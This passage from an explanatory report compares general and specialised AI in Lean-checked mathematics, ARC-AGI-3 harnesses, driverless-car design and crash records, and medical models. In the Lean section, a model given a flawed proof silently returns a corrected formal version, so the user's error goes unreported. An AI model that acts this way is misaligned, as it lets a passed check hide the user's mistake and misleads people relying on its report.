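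One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the majority that have no Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reviewed 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven of interest, only one of which had been checked in Lean (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). The model could write proofs much faster than experts could read them, so its improved ability to solve problems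 increased the need for a proof checker.

Lean can check, for example, a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A correct proof factors the expression into (x − 1)²(x + 1) and uses the fact that neither the square nor x + 1 is negative in this range. Lean can multiply out the factors to confirm that they match the original expression. If someone wrote (x − 1)(x + 1)² by mistake, Lean would reject the step. At x = 0, for instance, the original expression is 1, but the wrong factors give −1.

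Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a proof containing this mistake and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a correct Lean proof, which had the right factors and passed the check. The claim was true, but the user's written proof was still wrong. A Lean check establishes that the formal statement follows from the formal definitions, but not that a person's written argument is sound or that the formal statement means what the person intended.

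In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code and the published paper differ in several places. At one step, the paper bounds a function's size using four extra derivatives of the input, whereas the Lean code uses five and so proves a weaker result. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported.

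Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. That result covers all possible texts, including the worst, so programs could still translate normal papers well. Anthropic used a group of agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and experts judged that the translation worked, according to Quanta Magazine. Two months later the company needed only 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math says it found 96 small, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalising another enormous proof.

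General models have therefore also taken over much of the translation, which people did for the 2024 olympiad. Lean still checks the proofs. A language model can judge a proof too, but it may overlook the same mistakes as the model that wrote it, so somebody would have to check its verdict. Lean applies fixed rules through a small core program that mathematicians can examine. Once they trust that program, they can accept a proof of any length from any solver, provided they have read the formal statement and its definitions. People still have to do that reading, and four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

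Narrow checkers can also contain mistakes. HAGeo's developers had an olympiad gold medallist check its proofs by hand because AlphaGeometry had produced some wrong ones, possibly through programming errors. Checking is harder still in vehicles, where the checkers rely on uncertain measurements of the road.

### Puzzles: the same model in two harnesses

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, an agent plays simple grid games without being told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day the model was released in September 2026, reports two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

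The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by the model's developer. This harness keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses a long history into a summary instead of dropping the oldest part.

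| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores came from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both use maximum effort. The better result also cost less, at $18,817 for the whole test compared with $26,098. The effort setting hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter harness. Even with effort set to none, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting turns off hidden reasoning, then keeping hidden reasoning between requests cannot explain the whole gain, and the way the harness handles the history must also matter.

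Neither harness contains a map reader, a maze solver or any other component built for these games. The gain comes from context management, a general function that would be just as useful in a long programming task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text the model wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra are consistent with this finding.

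The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. There, Astra wrote its own narrow tools for each game. For one maze game with guards, it built a route finder, then a program for combat, then one for moving patrols, and it checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. An agent that can do this still uses specialised programs, but its developers may not have to predict which ones it will need or supply them.

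### Cheap and certain scoring

A computer can score a program, a formal proof or a puzzle level quickly and nearly always correctly. A developer with more computing power can therefore let a model learn from more attempts, as with self-play in Go. After training, the same scoring helps the model choose among its own attempts, as o3 did with its slow, simple programs. A hospital, by contrast, may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out.

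OpenAI's results suggest that gains may be larger in competitive programming than on larger software projects. From an early version of o1 to the final one, the CodeForces rating rose from 1258 to 1673, or from the 62nd to the 89th percentile. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 larger software projects without public tests, the share solved at the first attempt rose by only 3 percentage points, to 63.9%. The two scales are not directly comparable, and other differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap.

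General training evidently also works with less exact scoring, since the olympiad results of 2025 involved proofs written in English, which no program can mark with certainty. However, olympiad problems have known solutions, and experts can mark an answer in a few hours. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten research-level problems, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. ARC Prize similarly cautions that in its own games, unlike in most of the real world, the same action always has the same effect and the goal is fixed.

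Narrow programs such as test runners, proof checkers and game code also produce the exact scores in these fields. AlphaProof's training depended on the proof checker Lean, and in September 2026 developers were still training language models for programming contests by running the code the models wrote. A narrow checker can therefore help a general model replace a narrow solver. Where nobody can build such a checker, developers need another training signal, and success in contests is a weak guide to how soon a general model will catch up with specialized systems.

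## Self-driving vehicles: evidence from deployed systems

No program can verify that a lane change is safe the way Lean verifies a proof, partly because other people react to what the car does. Several companies nevertheless run driverless taxis in American cities, and they disagree about how much of the driving a single learned model should do.

### The modular stack

For more than two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the usual order:

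1. Sensing: cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, collect raw data.
2. Localisation: the software matches the data to a detailed map to find the car's exact position.
3. Perception: it detects and classifies objects and estimates how fast they are moving.
4. Prediction: it forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds.
5. Planning: it chooses a safe and comfortable path.
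6. Control: it turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

For example, perception might pass planning a list of vehicles with their positions and speeds. If the car brakes for no reason, engineers can read the list to see whether perception reported an obstacle that wasn't there or planning overreacted to a real one. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) add that fixed interfaces let a company verify one module by itself and later replace it without reverifying the whole car, if the new module meets the same specification.

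Nebot and Berrio Perez show what this design handles badly by comparing two roads with the same amount of free space ahead. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where the car can normally drive on. The other runs past a school that has just let out, with a school bus waiting on one side and parked cars on the other, and children may step out between them. Engineers can write a rule for schools, but the right speed may also depend on whether it is a holiday. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers spending years on such rules and still finding new rare cases.

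Verifying modules separately also becomes harder as they improve. Another driver's next move depends on what the car does, so prediction and planning each need the other's output to work well. Ullrich and colleagues point out that once modules have circular dependencies, the car can behave badly even when every value they exchange is within its permitted range.

### Learning the whole task

In an end-to-end driving system, one network takes in sensor data and outputs a path or the steering and acceleration, so nobody has to decide in advance which details of a scene matter. Early end-to-end networks could steer only in fairly simple highway scenes. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute the method's revival in the 2020s to data from large fleets of customers' cars. Developers typically train the network to imitate good human drivers, then use reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations,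 many of them simulated.

Tesla switched to a single network in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the modular version was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve, a start-up founded in 2017, trained a single model for the whole task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies expect to win in the long run because, as Sutton argues, simple designs gain most from scale, though they also need investors to believe this.

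### Waymo's design, followed through one scene

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs the leading driverless taxi service. Its design has features of both approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes three jointly trained networks and a separate check, and gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead while the lanes around it are clear. Put in order, the parts would handle the scene roughly like this:

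1. The sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a readable list of objects, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that carry details the readable list leaves out. This part is built for speed. It finds a stopped vehicle and enough room to pass.
2. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, processes the camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's general-purpose model Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving. It recognises the fire and outputs a signal that passing is a bad idea.
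3. The world decoder receives both outputs. It predicts what other road users will do and outputs a path for the car, in this case a turn or a different route.
4. A separate validation layer checks the path and can block it.

The car uses both the encoder and the vision-language model because they fail in different ways. If a person steps out from behind the burning vehicle, the car has to brake before the vision-language model has finished. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* stated that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and, by themselves, too poor at judging space. Waymo had tried the simpler design with EMMA, a model built on Gemini that went straight from camera images to a planned path. Its researchers published EMMA in 2024 and reported that it reasoned poorly about space and needed a lot of computation. Waymo's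 co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that such a model is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

This is the second sense of "need", because the general model can reason about the scene but not fast enough to control the car. Faster chips or smaller models could remove that need, and better training might also improve the model's spatial reasoning.

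The vision-language model and the decoder are too large to run in a car, so Waymo distils them. It first adapts its large model to three jobs: driving, simulating traffic, and acting as a critic that finds poor driving in the logs. It then trains a smaller student model for each job. The student in the car keeps the large model's structure, so it should still have a separate part that outputs objects, unlike the merged language models described earlier.

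According to Waymo, the readable outputs help validate the car's path, build simulated scenes and score the driving. They don't fully explain a decision, because the decoder also receives the embeddings. An engineer who checks the object list has checked only part of the information that determined the path. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists written rationales among the model's outputs, but a plausible rationale may not be the actual reason for a turn.

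### How independent is the safety check?

Waymo calls the validation layer independent and "non-negotiable". The layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and is supposed to stop the car from following one that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

The layer gives a weaker guarantee than a proof checker. It is partly learned, since Waymo describes it as AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning. It can also stop only what its tests cover. If the vision-language model failed to recognise the fire, a path through the clear lane might break no traffic law and hit nothing, so the layer might approve it. The December post also lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the decoder's outputs, so the layer appears to get some of its information from the system it checks. It might therefore miss a pedestrian that the encoder missed.

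The driving model, the simulator and the critic also all derive from the same large model. Waymo presents this as an advantage because improving the large model improves all three. But if the large model represents a hazard badly, the car could mishandle it, the simulator could rarely generate it and the critic could overlook it. The 2016 theorem on redundant parts showed how much safety depends on failures being close to independent, and nobody outside Waymo can measure how independent the failures are here. Waymo's two posts give no figures for how often the validation layer blocks a path or how many of the blocked paths would have ended in a crash.

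Waymo explains more convincingly why it wants such a layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. He gave no figures, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends to regulators favour a company with its head start. Still, Waymo has little obvious reason to keep a costly extra component if its own tests show no benefit.

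### Tesla, Wayve, Mobileye and General Motors

| Company | Learned core | What engineers add |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Encoder, vision-language model and decoder, trained jointly | Readable objects and maps, detailed road maps, validation layer |
| General Motors | Sensor encoders and path generator, trained jointly | Readable objects and maps, limits on the path |
| Mobileye | Separate models for sensing, planning and acting | Fixed safety rules, a crowd-sourced map, overlapping sensors |
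| Wayve | One network for the whole task | A "safety expert sub-system", with few details published |
| Tesla | One network from cameras to controls | Little published |

General Motors and Mobileye both call their approach "compound AI" but mean different things by it. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes General Motors' system, in which errors in the final path can adjust the shared network that processes the sensor data, much as in Waymo's design. One part of the system turns the sensor data into readable tracks and maps, which the path generator uses along with the embeddings. Guardrails then enforce physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal thinks an end-to-end model with guardrails alone would still be hard to inspect and validate. He rates each kind of system on data needs, safety and ease of testing, but these ratings are an engineer's judgements rather than measurements.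 The company plans to distil all its products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, from this one system.

The system described in Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) keeps more of the older stack. Engineers develop perception, planning and control independently, and use several kinds of sensor and algorithm in parallel so that one can compensate for another. Its safety model, RSS, consists of fixed principles that Mobileye says "don't need to be learned". The company says these principles reduce variance, repeating the bias-variance argument its leaders made the year before. The post has no data on how often the parallel paths fail together.

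Understanding AI argues that the companies are more alike than their marketing suggests. "End-to-end" describes a way of training, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out, and a modular network can be trained that way too. Understanding AI reasons that without its sensor-fusion encoder, Waymo's model would closely resemble those of Tesla and Wayve. Wayve has described an "emergency reflex" that can use extra sensors, which sounds a little like Waymo's encoder. Waymo's August post also supports the argument. The company has merged many small modules into a few large models so that data, rather than "brittle human priors", determines what matters.

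The argument holds for the learned core. Engineers at Waymo, Tesla and Wayve now leave most of the driving to large networks, as Sutton would have predicted. The argument is less convincing for the parts around the core. Waymo has kept lidar, detailed maps and a separate check on every path, all narrow components, while consolidating nearly everything else. Anguelov says there is no consensus yet on whether the core should be a single component.

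### More data, and a test that reacts

Whether more data would make the added structure unnecessary can depend on the test. In an open-loop test, researchers compare a network's planned path with what a driver did in a recording, where, as Waymo notes, the traffic does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the network has to handle the results of its own errors.

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which more training data improved open-loop scores along a power law, a pattern Hoffmann's group also found for language models, but closed-loop gains levelled off. The team, which includes researchers from Mercedes-Benz, investigated whether the planner's design was responsible, using a driving simulator with 220 short test routes, each built around one difficulty, such as merging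 or giving way.

Their network turned six camera images into a grid of 100 by 100 cells showing the surroundings from above, and a planner then used the grid to choose a path. The team limited how much of the grid the planner received:

| Planner's view of the grid | Pieces | Mean open-loop error | Routes driven successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10,000 | 1.45 m | 36.4% |
| Far left and right hidden | 6,000 | 1.53 m | 42.0% |
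| Same, cells merged 2 × 2 | 1,500 | 1.43 m | 48.2% |
| Same, cells merged 4 × 4 | 375 | 1.43 m | 57.4% |
| Same, cells merged 5 × 5 | 240 | 1.73 m | 40.9% |

Merging the cells into 375 pieces raised the success rate by 21 percentage points but changed the open-loop error by two centimetres. A developer who tested only against recordings would have seen almost no reason to prefer the better design. The researchers suspect that the planner with the full view had memorised landmarks from its training routes. Plots of its attention showed sharp peaks at distant, irrelevant places and, in one case, almost no attention to oncoming traffic. Restricting the view left less room for such shortcuts, but restricting it too tightly removed information the planner needed, an example of the bias-variance trade-off.

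Two other changes raised the success rate. The first was to have the planner output the path and the speed separately, which raised success from 51.7% to 57.4%, mainly because the car steered better. Most simple planners instead output a series of positions at fixed times, which combines the two. The second was to use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into one plausible plan. A conventional planner that has seen drivers pass an obstacle on both sides may output the average of the two paths, which leads straight into the obstacle. Diffusion added only another 2 points once the path and speed were separate.

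The choice of planner mattered more as the data grew. The researchers trained both kinds of planner on five datasets, each about twice the size of the last. The conventional planner did slightly better on the small datasets, but its improvement slowed after about 8,000 scenes, as in the earlier studies. The diffusion planner kept improving steadily up to the largest dataset. With the additional routes, the complete system went from 55.3% to 72.7% and learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. The levelling-off in earlier work was therefore at least partly due to the planners, rather than to a fixed limit on learning from driving data.

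Even with more data, the best version still failed on 27% of the routes, and it ran a red light in 19% of the failed runs. A separate check on traffic laws is meant to catch this error, but it would also have to detect the light. These results come from a simulator. In a smaller test on real recordings, the same changes also helped, but the gains were much smaller, about 1 point out of 100 for each part of the restriction.

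Training also used a narrow system. The planner learned by imitating a hand-written driving program that had access to exact simulator data no real car has, such as the positions of other vehicles. The evidence for readable outputs is less favourable. The team kept object detection as a training target but dropped others, such as mapping, because in early tests they slowed the system without clearly improving its closed-loop driving. If this also holds for real cars, most readable outputs would have to be justified by their use in inspection and approval rather than by better driving.

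### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The figures in the table come from Waymo's own safety page, which uses the crash reports the company must file with the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
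| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. The published numbers imply about three serious crashes for Waymo, compared with 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Because Waymo had so few serious crashes, that estimate is much less precise than the injury estimate, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

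An outside group reached a similar conclusion by another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers often leave crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that this was so for about 22% of the 736 crashes, across all companies, that happened on public roads with the automation engaged.

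After the researchers' exclusions, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, random variation means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, before allowing for mistakes in the researchers' judgements. The researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, but they had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

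Results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate reduction of 35% in San Francisco and 71% in Los Angeles, while Waymo's injury figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%). The two sources count different crashes over different years, and IIHS did not adjust for the districts or times of day in which the cars drove. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little by 2024, its crash rate in the IIHS data was 4% above the human rate.

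Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these made up nearly half of all its injury crashes. A better driving model can prevent only some of the crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

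Both comparisons use average drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, so a careful, sober driver would be a harder standard. Cars with a low average crash rate can also still have particular weaknesses. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data*, a news report on the company's record in Phoenix.

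### Tesla's driverless service

In July 2026 Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, the total had reached 3.1 million miles by 18 October, and Tesla counted no injuries, airbag deployments, or pedestrians or cyclists hit over that distance. The company estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag deployments over the same distance. The comparison uses local police data, according to the Russian news report *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026).

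If Tesla's estimate for human drivers is right, a fleet that crashed as often as they do would have about one chance in 9,000 of driving 3.1 million miles without an injury crash, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. But the record is too short to compare Tesla with Waymo. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average about two over that distance and would have none about one time in eight. The record is also too short to say much about serious injuries, because at Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, human drivers would average only about 0.5 serious-injury crashes in 3.1 million miles.

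AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article produced partly with AI, reports that Tesla's total excludes rides with a safety monitor on board and test cars with steering wheels. NHTSA's files contained 43 crash reports for the driverless service, some of them from rides with monitors. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. In one, a car carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb. Nobody was hurt, so a count of injuries would not include this error. Four more reports involved test cars of Tesla's new Cybercab model with people at the wheel, including a collision at 53 mph. AutoGuide and Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* both report that Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four as confidential.

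*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, claims that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than mileage. The public numbers are not enough to confirm or refute this. Crash reports roughly doubled between July and November while driverless mileage grew about eightfold by October, but some of those reports come from supervised rides, whose mileage is missing from Tesla's total. NHTSA is also looking into reports that the cars exceeded speed limits near schools, though without causing injuries.

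### Why the records do not isolate the design

The closest comparison is in Austin, where both companies carry passengers. By June, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles there, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles. By October, Tesla had driven 2.1 million miles there with no injury crashes. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would average about one injury crash over that distance and would have none a third of the time, so the two records are compatible with equal safety.

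Even a clear difference in safety between Waymo and Tesla would have several possible causes. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps, while Tesla's driverless cars rely on cameras. If Waymo proved safer, the reason could be the lidar rather than the separate safety check, and a single end-to-end network could use lidar too. The companies' service areas, hours and speeds also differ. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that Waymo's hardware costs about ten times as much per vehicle as a comparable Tesla's, so a fair comparison of the designs would also have to include cost.

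Remote help is even harder to account for. When the service began, Tesla's staff could observe the cars and intervene, and Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports. An intervention that prevents a crash may never appear in those reports. Teoh and colleagues note that the federal form does not distinguish between a person who steers the car remotely and one who only advises it. Companies also don't have to publish their mileage, so the IIHS study could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

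Waymo's 271 million miles cover several generations of software, and the IIHS data end in 2024, a year before the company described its current system, so the record does not test a single fixed design. It shows that a company using specialised components can operate more safely than average human drivers on the streets it serves, but it cannot show how many crashes those components prevented.

A company could answer that question by replaying its own recordings of each case in which the check blocked a path, letting the simulated car follow that path instead, and counting the collisions. It could test the lidar or the maps the same way by switching them off, but it would have to retrain the model without them first, because a network trained to use lidar would probably drive badly without it. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility in training was far better with all three kinds of sensor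 than with fewer, but he gave no crash figures.

Such a count could still leave out much of a check's value to the company. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from General Motors' Cruise unit later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Each crash was enough to shut down a driverless programme. A developer may therefore keep a safety check that barely changes the average crash rate if it makes such a crash less likely.

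## Medicine: trials and benchmark comparisons

Medical researchers can randomly assign doctors or patients to use an AI system, which isolates its effect much better than a driving record can. However, the main trials so far compare AI with ordinary practice, so most direct comparisons of specialised and general models come from benchmarks.

Developers specialise medical AI in three main ways. They fine-tune a general language model on medical text, have a general model retrieve information from a collection of medical sources, or build a network for a single job such as reading mammograms. The evidence is weak for fine-tuning and better for retrieval and single-purpose image readers.

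### Further training on medical text

In 2023, building language models specifically for medicine seemed worthwhile. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that models with only 345 million parameters, trained on clinical text and fine-tuned for a particular task, clearly beat general models given only instructions and examples. As better open general models appeared, developers usually built a medical version of each, often by training it further on journal articles.

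Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether this extra training helped. They compared ten medical language models (7 to 70 billion parameters) with the general models they were built from, so each pair differed only in the medical training. They chose the best instructions and examples for each model separately, and counted a win only if it was unlikely to be due to chance. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%.

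Earlier papers had often reported gains because they compared models of different sizes or gave every model the same prompt, which might suit the new model better than the old one. Jeong's group suggests that the general models may already have been trained on much of the same medical literature. Clinical notes also contain more jargon, abbreviations and grammatical errors than journal articles. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on a particular test's questions, the medical versions did better by an average of 1.6% on medical knowledge, but not on clinical notes.

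Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models*, reached a similar conclusion using case challenges from medical journals and tasks such as summarising documents. In their most striking result, a medical model, OpenBioLLM-8B, scored 30% on one set of cases, while the general Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.3%. However, the two models were not a matched pair because, according to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B started from the plain version of Llama, which lacks the "Instruct" version's training in following instructions. The 70-billion-parameter pair was matched, and on another set of cases the medical model scored 66.4% and the general one 65%, so the medical training made little difference.

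*BRIDGE* (2025) ranks 95 models on text from clinical practice. The best medical model, MedGemma-27B, came 14th, but it beat several larger general models, including one with 80 billion parameters. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own computers and cannot run the largest models may therefore save money by using a smaller fine-tuned model, even though a general model leads the ranking.

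The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. The pattern matches Wiedmann and colleagues' results in astronomy, where a specialist model trained on text added nothing to a general model that could already read the astronomy literature.

### Medical images

A general model has probably seen far fewer labelled scans than medical articles, so specialist training might help more with images than with text. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 12 datasets of X-rays, eye images, skin lesions and tissue samples. They compared general models with medical models from the same families, usually of similar size.

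The measure for diagnosis is how often a model gave a higher score to an image with the disease than to one without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. For questions about images, it is the percentage of correct answers. The table shows the general models' average lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A minus sign means the medical models led.

| Models compared | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
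|---|---|---|
| Both as released | −4 (−11 to 3) | −7 (−12 to −1) |
| General model trained on the task, medical model as released | 18 (5 to 31) | 9 (3 to 14) |
| Both trained on the task, with images unfamiliar to the medical model | 5 (−1 to 11) | 6 (0 to 11) |

As released, the medical models answered questions better than the general models, but their lead in diagnosis could be due to chance. After a little local training, the general models did better. For diagnosis, the researchers left the general network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. This raised the general models' average score on a set of chest X-rays from 50.4% to 84.5%.

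The local training took little computation but sometimes used a lot of data. The chest X-ray set has 223,414 training images, and the medical models in that comparison were not given the same extra training. Zhong's group presents this as a practical choice for a hospital, which can either use a medical model as it comes or adapt a general one. The adapted system also combines a general tool with a narrow one, because the classifier on top of the general network does only one task.

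When general and medical models received the same further training, the general ones kept a small lead on images outside the medical models' original training. The study's four main questions do not include a comparison of adapted general and medical models on images covered by that original training, where it should help most. Zhong and colleagues also tested the models in two agent frameworks, in which several copies of a model discuss a case, and found no significant difference between the gains of general and medical models. They recommend building medical agents on much larger general models that can reason, but they have not tested this advice, since nearly all the models in their agent tests had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

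### Retrieval from medical sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a chosen collection, such as clinical guidelines and journal articles, and a general model uses the results to write an answer. The model's weights do not change, so a clinical RAG tool combines a general model with a narrow source.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, revised in 2026, tested four widely used clinical RAG tools and 20 recent language models on requests for medical advice. They built the test as follows:

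1. Doctors selected 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties. They changed details that could identify a patient.
2. Specialists chose ten altered versions of each case, with changes such as an extra item in the medical history that should not affect the advice. This gave 1,000 variants.
3. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and doctors reduced these to 4,249 distinct options.
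4. Three doctors rated each option from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and 9 means that leaving it out could. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.
5. A language model compared each system's advice with the rated options. It agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting her cancer doctor and an allergist. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and medicines to prevent another reaction. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as an example of a stronger response and Gemini's as a weaker one.

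The advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no action. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

The four RAG tools had the lowest severe-error rates, with no significant differences among them. As a group, they also scored higher overall than the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best freely downloadable one, and their performance fell less when irrelevant details changed.

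It is less clear how much of this lead came from retrieval. When the researchers added instructions asking for complete advice, the general models improved and the RAG tools got worse. Wu's group thinks the tools' developers had probably already written careful medical instructions into them. A hospital could write such instructions for a general model without buying a separate tool. However, the RAG tools as a group stayed ahead under every set of instructions. To measure the effect of retrieval, a researcher would have to run the same tool with its search turned off.

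### What the NOHARM score rewards

The overall score, called F1, combines precision (P), the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall (R), the share of appropriate actions that it recommended:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A system with 90% precision and 60% recall would score 72%. Both measures weight potential harm at 1 if mild, 8 if moderate and 24 if severe. Suppose a case calls for seven actions, and the harm from omitting each could be severe for one, moderate for two and mild for four. The weights total 44. A system that misses only the severe one has a recall of 20/44, or 45%, while a system that misses only the four mild ones has a recall of 91%.

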